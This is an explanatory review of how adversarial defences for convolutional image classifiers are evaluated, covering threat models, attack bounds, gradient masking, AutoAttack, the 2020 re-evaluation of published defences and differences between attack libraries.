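# Comparing adversarial defences for convolutional neural networks: shared benchmarks, their limits, and the case of driving

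## What is measured when two defences are compared?

An adversarial defence is a change to an image-recognition network's training, input processing or decision rule that is meant to keep the network correct when somebody deliberately alters an image to deceive it. Researchers have worked on such defences since 2013, and they often cite the cameras of self-driving cars as a reason. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and complained that it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail. Most papers report a single percentage, robust accuracy, which usually depends on more than the defence, so ranking defences by it can mislead.

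### The network and the altered image

A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns one score for each class it knows. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs on which much of this research runs, has ten classes. Each of its pictures measures 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. Between input and scores lie layers of units. A unit multiplies values from the previous layer by weights that training has fixed, adds them up, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. The usual rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write a whole layer as

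vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ vᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), with ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Each unit in a convolutional layer draws on only a small window of the picture, and the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the window. A small CNN in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) has 16 filters of 4 by 4 pixels, then 32 more, then 100 units that each draw on the whole previous layer. For the MNIST handwritten digits, this network has 4,804 ReLU units, which is tiny by current standards. A network's answer is the class with the highest score, and its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly.

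Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that accuracy on clean images guarantees little about accuracy on slightly altered ones. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network label x + r as l while keeping x + r a valid picture. They called the results adversarial examples. AlexNet, a well-known CNN of the time, labelled every photograph in one such set an ostrich, though the changes were barely visible. Random noise is far less harmful. Noise that made handwritten digits almost unreadable still left about half of them correctly classified, while tailored changes with roughly a sixteenth of the spread left none.

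Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For a unit connected to a whole CIFAR-10 picture, moving each value this way by 8/255, about 3% of its range, raises the sum by roughly 96 times the average weight size. These invisible changes add up because they all push the sum the same way, whereas random noise mostly cancels out.

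### Writing down what the attacker may do

"Hardly visible" is no basis for a measurement, so researchers replace it with a threat model: a set Δ of allowed changes, and a statement of what the attacker knows. The set is nearly always a ball around the original picture,

Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε},

where ε is the perturbation budget and p picks the norm, that is, the way of measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. On CIFAR-10 the customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255: digital pictures store each colour value in steps from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move every one of the 3,072 values up or down by at most eight steps. The customary ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

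Neither set contains the other. A picture with every colour value changed by the full 8/255 lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single colour value by 127 steps, which the ℓ∞ rule forbids. Scores under the two norms therefore measure resistance to different sets of changes, even if both papers use the word "robust".

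The budget also has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. The definition in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) requires the perturbation to change the network's label but not a human annotator's. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions a paper that used too large a budget, reporting 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Above ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so a score like that mainly shows that the attack was weak.

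Norm balls are a rather crude stand-in for "looks the same". Croce and colleagues treat resistance to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation or an adversarial patch (a printed region that an attacker sticks onto the scene) can fall outside these balls without confusing a human viewer.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the network and its defence, including the weights. A black-box attacker can only query the network, or build a substitute and find inputs that fool it, which may also fool the target.

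### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. With n test images xᵢ, true labels yᵢ and scores f(·)_c for each class c:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · #{ i : argmax_c f(xᵢ + δ)_c = yᵢ for every δ ∈ Δ }.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the picture unchanged is always allowed. The definition requires the network to be right for every permitted change, and there are too many to try. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a stored picture has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted pictures, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

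Some methods are faster than trying them all, but no quick method always works. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. The difficulty comes from the number of possible patterns of ReLUs being on or off. For a fixed pattern, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the small digit CNN above has 4,804 units.

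Attacks and proofs give upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. If an attack finds an allowed change that fools the network, that image is not robust. If the attack fails, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a change that would fool the network. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof method establishes for some images that no allowed change can fool the network, and leaves the rest undecided. The share of images with a proof, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound.

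Most attacks start from the loss L(θ, x, y), the quantity that training pushes down. Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and pushes the loss up by changing the picture. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does it in one move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

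The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each colour value would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full budget at once. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

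xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker often begins from a random point inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested one defended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and α = 2. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. They also ran the seven-step attack without access to the network's gradients. Accuracy was then 64.2% on pictures made against an independently trained copy and 86.0% on pictures made against an undefended copy, only 1.3 points below the clean accuracy.

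*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* showed how far off these bounds can be for a small network by computing the robust accuracy of the digit CNN exactly. This was feasible because most ReLUs cannot switch within a small ball around a given picture. At ε = 0.1, on average only about 121 of the 4,804 might switch, and a solver for mixed yes-or-no and numerical problems could handle those. At the much larger budget of ε = 0.4, with a version of the network trained for that budget, accuracy under PGD was 60.78%, the best earlier proof guaranteed 37.51%, and the exact value was 51.02%. The attack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by nearly ten points, and the proof underestimated it by more than thirteen.

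The time needed to compute robust accuracy exactly depends on the network's training as well as its size. At ε = 0.1, the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for a network trained for provable robustness. It took 136 seconds for the same architecture trained on PGD examples, and could only place robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it placed a larger network's robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%, a narrow range, but this network's clean accuracy was only 27%. Exact computation is infeasible for the large networks that top the rankings, and their published figure is almost always an upper bound from an attack.

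### The families of defence

Different defences change different parts of the pipeline, and some of these changes interfere with the measurement. Most of the defences researchers compare fall into six families, though surveys such as Chattopadhyay and colleagues' list others.

Adversarial training feeds the network adversarial examples while it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and FGSM pictures half and half, and the error of a digit classifier on FGSM pictures fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a score against the very attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM pictures overfit to them and have no resistance to PGD. They proposed a more general objective:

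min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst allowed change to a picture, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights for which these worst changes do little harm on average. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training pictures, then updates the weights on the altered pictures as if they were ordinary data. This takes a lot of computation and requires a large network; small ones ended up giving every image the same label. Even so, this family of defences has lasted best. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that the current record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 74%, set by a network trained on 300 million generated images.

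Input preprocessing alters the image before the network receives it, for instance by rounding colour values to a few levels to try to remove small perturbations. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and plain FGSM and PGD attacks cannot use it to choose how to change the image. These attacks may therefore fail even when all the adversarial examples still exist, an effect known as gradient masking.

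Purification uses a generative model, which has learned what natural pictures look like, to rebuild the input before it is classified. For each input, some designs search for the closest picture that the model can produce. Croce and colleagues point out that calculating gradients through such a search is very difficult or extremely computationally demanding, for someone testing the defence as much as for an attacker.

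Randomised defences change the network or its input at random, for example by adding fresh noise at every run. The same picture may then get different labels on different runs, so the definition of robust accuracy given above no longer quite applies. Before measuring it, evaluators have to decide whether "correct" means correct on every run, on average, or by majority vote.

Detection with rejection lets a defence refuse to classify a picture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe ADNet, a separate network that flags suspicious pictures and need not belong to any particular classifier. Refusing an adversarial picture presumably counts as a success, but the score must also account for clean pictures that are wrongly refused, because otherwise a detector that refused everything would score perfectly.

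Certified methods aim to produce networks with provable properties, often by limiting how fast the scores can change as the picture changes (a Lipschitz bound). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-bounded networks the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for certification at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes a rival approach but reports that one of these networks still beats it at that perturbation budget.

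A certified figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attacked figure is an upper bound, so a defence with a certified 60% may be more robust than one with an attacked 65%. It makes more sense to compare the two figures on the same network, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) does, with accuracy under attack as the limit on what any proof could reach. The norm has to match as well. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) finds accuracy under attack well above certified accuracy at small budgets and attributes the gap to the pessimism of certificates. But the certificates are for ℓ2 changes and the attacks are for ℓ∞ changes, so the gap does not show how pessimistic the certificates are. When everything matches, the two figures can be very close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable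 Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and found an accuracy of 93.96% under their attacks.

### A thousand images

Suppose a defended network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack X finds adversarial examples for 300 of the 900, so a paper that used X would report a robust accuracy of 60%. Attack Y finds them for 250, so a paper that used Y would report 65%. X had failed on 100 of those 250 images, so the two attacks together succeed on 400. Only 500 images survive both, and robust accuracy is therefore at most 50%.

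All three percentages are correct. Y is the weaker attack by its own score, but it still lowers the joint figure by ten points because it succeeds on some images where the other attack fails. Averaging the two scores would give 62.5%, which is misleading because an attacker can use whichever method works on a given image. The results therefore have to be combined image by image. Even then, 50% is only an upper bound, since a third attack might lower it further. If someone could prove 420 of the images safe, the true value would lie between 42% and 50%, but these tests could not narrow that range.

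Real attacks usually overlap more than X and Y do. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, on a defence for which Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. One of the four attacks did not lower the clean accuracy of 79.28%. The other three, each used alone, lowered it to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%, and all four together lowered it to 18.50%. The most effective attack alone caused most of the drop, and adding the others lowered accuracy by about two more points.

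So robust accuracy depends on both the defence and the test, and "defence A scores 60%" is incomplete without the threat model and the attacks. A weak test can overstate some defences much more than others, and so change their order, as Croce and Hein's results show. Under one of their four attacks, a defence by Zhang and Xu kept 71.40% accuracy and an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues kept 44.75%, both at a perturbation limit of 8/255 on the same CIFAR-10 test images. Under all four attacks, Zhang and Xu's defence fell to 36.45%, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04%.

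## Why do two tests of the same defence give different results?

Zhang and Xu's defence lost half its score when Croce and Hein changed the attack but kept the network, the images and the budget the same. PGD and similar attacks are searches, and whoever runs one has to choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the loss to maximise and when to stop. Users often leave some of these settings at the software's defaults without thinking about them.

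### The attacker's settings

The strength of a PGD attack depends on both the number of steps and their length. An attack that starts from the original picture and takes seven steps of 1/255 can move a colour value by 7/255 at most, so it never reaches the edge of an 8/255 budget. More steps usually help at first, as they did against Mądry and colleagues' network. But Croce and Hein found that the loss stops rising after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps gave no better final result. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that PGD with 1,000 steps was not a very strong attack. A high step count in a paper is therefore poor evidence that the defence was tested hard.

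No fixed step length for PGD suits every network. Croce and Hein tried ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. On average ε/4 did best, but the best choice varied from defence to defence. The 2ε step, which can cross the whole allowed range at once, did much worse on most networks and did best mainly on those with unreliable gradients. Croce and Hein suspect that on those networks, PGD with such long steps works as a kind of informed random search.

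A tester can also restart the attack from several random points and count the picture as fooled if any run succeeds. Extra runs can only lower the defence's score, but eventually they make little difference. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, accuracy under 50-step PGD levelled off as the number of restarts rose to 1,000, and it stayed above the accuracy under AutoAttack.

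The loss seems to matter more than any of this. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the −log p that training pushes down. A common alternative is the margin,

margin = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y,

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and y is the correct class. The margin is positive exactly when the network gets the picture wrong. Over 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, an improved PGD by Croce and Hein left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin. Their improvement to the step rule, by comparison, lowered the average by only one or two points whichever loss they used.

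Two tests can also differ in whether the attack aims at particular wrong classes. An untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong class currently seems easiest to reach and may get stuck, while a targeted attack tries several wrong classes in turn. Zhang and Xu's defence kept 49.40% accuracy under one untargeted attack with five restarts, but 37.54% when the same attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes.

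Results also depend on the attack's stopping rule. An attack may find a picture that fools the network and then move back to one that does not. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that many implementations return only the last picture, which is not always the best one. They also warn against comparing attacks by their number of steps, because a step takes two passes through the network in some attacks and many more in others.

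### A zero gradient next to an adversarial example

Poor settings weaken an attack on any network. Some defences also cause gradient masking, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) stresses that this can happen unintentionally. The gradient may not exist or may be numerically wrong, as with a rounding step. It may also vanish or change at random from run to run.

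A network with a single input value x and three classes is enough to show a vanishing gradient. Let its scores be

z₁ = 10,000 · (0.52 − x), z₂ = 0, z₃ = −50.

At x = 0.50 the scores are 200, 0 and −50, so the network predicts class 1, which we assume is correct. The boundary is at x = 0.52. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) can easily cross it. At x = 0.53, for example, the first score is −100 and the network predicts class 2.

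PGD with cross-entropy does not find this. The network gives the wrong classes a total probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the slope of the loss is about 10⁻⁸³. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, cannot store a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero. PGD uses the sign of the slope to choose its step, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not move. Restarting near x = 0.50 or running a thousand steps would fail for the same reason.

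Dividing all three scores by 1,000 doesn't change the network's answer for any x, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the scores at x = 0.50 are now 0.2, 0 and −0.05, the slope of the loss is about 6, and a single FGSM step moves x to 0.531, where the network misclassifies it. Without the division, the test would have made the network look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein tested the effect of rescaling the scores on a real defence, a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In their main experiment, which used the original scores, the network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under an attack on cross-entropy, and 40.22% under a combination of four attacks.

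On a network without masking, attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one, attacks that use gradients should beat those that do not, and an attack with no limit on the perturbation should fool the network every time. If any of these does not hold, evaluators have reason to suspect the gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found signs of masking in several trained networks, including one trained on FGSM pictures at 8/255. It also found them in adversarial interpolation, Zhang and Xu's method, which largely explains why their score depended so heavily on the attack.

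### AutoAttack, step by step

Croce and Hein gave all four attacks in AutoAttack fixed settings so that nobody could accidentally weaken the test by tuning them. A tester can save time by running each attack only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed, since one successful attack is enough to defeat the defence on a picture.

**APGD-CE** is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step length. It runs for 100 steps, starting with a step length of 2ε. After steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, it halves the step length if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has not improved since the last check and the step length did not change there. After each halving, it returns to the picture with the highest loss so far. The long early steps explore the allowed range before shorter steps refine the result. Each move also carries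 over a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the early steps from changing direction abruptly.

**APGD-DLR** keeps the step rule and replaces the loss with the difference-of-logits ratio ("logits" are the raw scores):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. In the three-class example it is −200/250 = −0.8 before and after the division by 1,000, and its slope is 8 in both cases, so the attack moves x in the right direction either way. AutoAttack uses a targeted version with a slightly different denominator. It spends 100 steps on each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

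**FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest change that fools the network instead of the most damaging change within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves toward a nearby point on it. The attack succeeds if the final change is within the budget. AutoAttack again aims it at nine target classes. FAB uses gradients, but those of the raw scores, and Croce and Hein found that it often still works on networks with masking.

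**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square regions of the picture, checks the network's scores after each change, and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries.

For an image that withstands every attack, this adds up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, compared with perhaps 20 steps for an ordinary PGD test. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) calls the method inefficient for this reason. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, say that running it often takes longer than training the network.

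The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five CIFAR-10 defences under attack in Croce and Hein's tests. Each row is named after the defence's authors. The perturbation budget was either 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
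| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Kim and Wang | 91.51 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 | 57.23 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

Carmon and colleagues' network, which was adversarially trained with extra data, scores similarly under all three gradient-based attacks. On Pang and colleagues' network, APGD-CE left 89.48% accuracy and APGD-DLR left none, though both used the same step rule and budget. Chan and colleagues' defence looks fairly robust under FAB and Square Attack but has almost no robustness under APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks could have badly misjudged any of these defences, except perhaps the first. APGD-DLR was the safest single choice. Across all the models tested,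 the accuracy it left was never more than 12 points above that left by the best individual attack, whereas for APGD-CE the gap once reached 89 points.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to defences from 35 papers, mostly from the leading conferences of the preceding two years. Among 49 networks without a random component, all but one had lower accuracy than published. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The median gap, calculated from their tables, is about four points. The accuracy of one MNIST defence, by Taghanaki and colleagues, dropped from a reported 64.25% to zero. All nine tests of randomised defences also gave lower figures than published, seven of them by more than 10 points.

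The exception was the network from Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81% where AutoAttack gave 52.84%. They had tested it with a PGD variant that used 200 steps and 180 restarts. Researchers could therefore get the right answer without AutoAttack if they attacked their own defence hard enough, but few had done so. Croce and Hein add that even researchers who tried to follow published evaluation guidelines sometimes failed, and they blame the need to tune attacks afresh for each defence.

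Accuracy fell by very different amounts under AutoAttack, which changed the ranking. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, Zhang and Xu's had the highest reported accuracy, 68.7%, but came seventeenth under AutoAttack. Carmon and colleagues' network came first, although its reported accuracy was more than six points lower. The exact order of these old defences no longer matters much, but a reader who compared the published numbers in early 2020 would have chosen one of the weaker ones.

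### What AutoAttack can miss

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and their own paper includes a defence against which AutoAttack's fixed settings fell well short. That defence, by Xiao and colleagues, makes the network's output jump abruptly, which gives gradient attacks little useful information. AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced the network's accuracy to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave one of the four, Square Attack, 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run, accuracy fell to 8.0%. They measured this on only 500 pictures, but sampling error at that size is a few points at most, so most of the gap is real.

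*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure that the usual checks for gradient masking do not detect. An attack tries to increase the margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, by raising the first or lowering the second. Sometimes these require moving the input in opposite directions, and the attack follows the steeper gradient even when there are no adversarial examples within reach that way. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the attack starts at x = 0 and can move up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct score steeply at first, so the attack goes to x = +2, where the network still classifies the input correctly. The adversarial examples are on the left, where the wrong score exceeds the correct one.

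Their remedy, margin decomposition, attacks in two stages. The first stage pushes only one part of the margin, switching parts between restarts, and the second pushes the whole margin from the point the first reached. On four defended networks with strongly imbalanced gradients, raising the wrong score alone fooled more pictures than attacking the full margin did. Six of the 17 defences they tested were susceptible, and on those the new attack brought accuracy more than two points lower than the best single attack they compared it with.

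Those two points come from a comparison with single attacks, so they don't measure the error of AutoAttack, which combines several. Ma and colleagues say that a combined version of their method, margin decomposition, beats AutoAttack on most of the 17 defences. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, from a group with no stake in margin decomposition, found AutoAttack stronger. It reports that one network's accuracy was 50.88% under AutoAttack, 51.47% under margin decomposition and 51.19% under the multi-targeted version of margin decomposition. For two further networks, adding a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

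Xie and colleagues continued this work with a loss that uses probabilities instead of raw scores. It subtracts the probability of the correct class from the highest probability given to a wrong one. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the loss involves every class, but it still concentrates on the two that decide the answer. On 29 of the top networks from the RobustBench rankings, they found that an attack using this loss was stronger than earlier single attacks. They also built a test set of a million pictures and found a significant gap between robustness on that set and on the standard ImageNet test images, so the choice of pictures also affects the score. The remaining error in AutoAttack looks small for ordinary adversarially trained networks, probably a point or less in most cases, but it can be ten points for networks with unusual components.

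TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, sometimes comes up in this context as a case against AutoAttack, but the evidence mostly counts against PGD. The method minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ Δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where CE is cross-entropy and KL measures how far the class probabilities for the altered picture are from those for the original. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and changed nothing between runs but the random seed. One run gave 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another gave 28.72% and 10.42%. Somebody who chose between them by PGD would have taken the second network, which has about half the robustness of the first.

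AutoAttack exposed the problem mainly through Square Attack, its one component that doesn't use gradients. On the second network, Square Attack left 12.15% accuracy, while each of the three gradient-based attacks left about 19%. Square Attack should not beat them by seven points on a network without this problem. AutoAttack runs it with a fixed number of queries. After the experience with Xiao and colleagues' defence, it would be useful to know how a longer run would change the 10.42%, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

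The masking depended on ordinary training choices such as batch size and β. Li and colleagues flagged a run when its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. At β = 3, they flagged all ten runs with 128 images per batch, seven of ten with 256, and none with 512. At β = 6, masking almost disappeared. It was rare on CIFAR-10, where they flagged one run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. This may be why *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) lists TRADES among the methods without masking and reports equivalent results from PGD and AutoAttack.

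During the bad runs, accuracy on altered training pictures sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the alterations work. Li and colleagues also track a quantity that is zero when an attack has converged and large when it has not. It jumped when the masking began, while PGD accuracy hardly changed. Checking this quantity takes little extra computation, because the evaluator already computes the necessary gradients.

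### One attack, several libraries

The differences described so far come from choices that a careful paper would state, but others come from the code. Most researchers take their attacks from a toolkit instead of writing their own. CleverHans dates from 2016, Foolbox from 2017, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) from 2018, AdverTorch from 2019 and DeepRobust from 2020. AdverTorch and DeepRobust are built on PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. ART and DeepRobust supply defences as well as attacks.

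Cinà and colleagues tested whether an attack's results depend on which implementation is used. Their benchmark, AttackBench, covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, drawn from the original authors' code and six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, DeepRobust, TorchAttacks and AdvLib). The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some undefended. The paper reports 815 experiments, though its own breakdown adds up to 650.

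To make the comparison fair, Cinà and colleagues wrapped each network in code that counts every forward and backward pass. Each attack got 2,000 passes per picture, enough for 1,000 steps of a simple attack, and the wrapper kept the best adversarial example found within that limit. Apart from a few changes needed to fit the limit, the attacks ran with their default settings, as a typical user would run them.

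The score, which they call optimality, does not depend on a single budget. For each picture they record the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeds. From these they draw a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and a stronger attack has less area under its curve. They then build an ideal attack by taking, for each picture, the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. With clean accuracy ρ, and ε₀ as the budget at which the ideal attack fools the network on every picture,

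optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the ideal attack).

If ρ·ε₀ is 9, the ideal attack's area is 3, and the tested attack's area is 4, then optimality is 5/6, or about 83%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The final score is the average over the networks.

The largest differences between versions of one attack concern APGD, the automatic PGD that AutoAttack relies on:

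| Data and norm | Better version | Worse version | Difference found in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% | 1 random start against 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | original, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% | 1 random start against 5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | original, 36.2% | DLR loss against cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | original, 39.1% | DLR loss against cross-entropy |

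The explanation for ART is convincing, because five starts use up the 2,000 passes before the attack has tried small perturbations. Without a limit on passes, the five starts would probably make ART's version the stronger one, so the default is a handicap only under this stopping rule. The explanation for ImageNet is less complete. AdvLib's version and the original performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, so the loss alone can hardly explain a gap of nearly 60 points, and something else about the ImageNet networks or the code probably contributed. Rerunning the original code with the other loss would have settled the question, but Cinà and colleagues did not do this.

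They found other wasted computation and some errors. Some implementations of FAB and of the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two scores separately, which uses two backward passes where one would do. TorchAttacks' version of the DeepFool attack crashed on some class labels, and one of Foolbox's attacks crashed while projecting its result back into the allowed range. Testers can see a crash, but when an attack finishes with a poor result, they can't tell from that result whether the attack was weak or the network is robust.

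An attack's optimality score does not convert directly into points of robust accuracy, because it averages over many perturbation budgets. An attack with a mediocre score may still work well at 8/255. AttackBench shows that attacks with the same name can differ in strength, but it does not establish how many published accuracies are wrong as a result, or by how much.

### Would a common toolkit be enough?

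If every group used the same library, the differences between versions of APGD would disappear, but any errors in the library would affect every group, so this is not obviously better. Cinà and colleagues mention DeepSec, an earlier platform that tested 16 attacks on 13 networks and was heavily criticised for flaws in its implementation.

The user would still have to connect the network to the library correctly. Most networks rescale a picture before processing it, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. Zarras and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing the limits* that an attack must reproduce these steps exactly to get correct gradients. The attack's budget also depends on these steps. If the network divides colour values by 0.25 and the tester applies a limit of 8/255 after the division, the limit on the actual picture is only 2/255, and the defence will look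 much stronger than it is. Failing to clip colour values to their valid range can have the opposite effect, because the attack may get credit for pictures that no image file could store.

The user also chooses the attacks. Zarras and colleagues built their testing tool on ART and PyTorch and ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on five small or older networks. These attacks all date from 2017 or earlier. They are reasonable for studying how simple networks fail, but a defence with masked gradients could withstand all four. Another group could use ART to run stronger attacks on the same network and publish a much lower robustness figure.

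Newer platforms try to provide more of the test procedure. *CANARY* includes 30 attacks, half white-box and half black-box, and 18 pre-trained models. It also has ten defences: four that process the image, four forms of adversarial training and two detectors. It computes 26 measures and combines them into scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with networks treated roughly as pupils and attacks as exam questions. Its developers ran 20 attacks on 15 models and published the results as a baseline.

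*CANARY*'s scores are hard to compare with others for two reasons. It increases the perturbation for each attack until a larger one no longer raises the error rate much, so different attacks use different perturbation sizes, and the result is not robust accuracy at any stated ε. It also uses item response theory, which assumes that all the questions, here the attacks, measure a single ability. Croce and Hein's figures give reason to doubt this. APGD-CE left Chan and colleagues' defence with 2.06% accuracy and Square Attack left it with 71.43%, but against Xiao and colleagues' defence Square Attack was the stronger of the two by almost 20 points. Each defence was weak against the attack that the other resisted better, which a difference in one ability alone would not explain.

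*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) offers more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules, including TRADES from 2019, and adds a check for masked gradients before the computationally intensive attacks start. The check addresses a real weakness, but the evidence that it works comes from Talluri's own tests, and no other group seems to have confirmed it yet.

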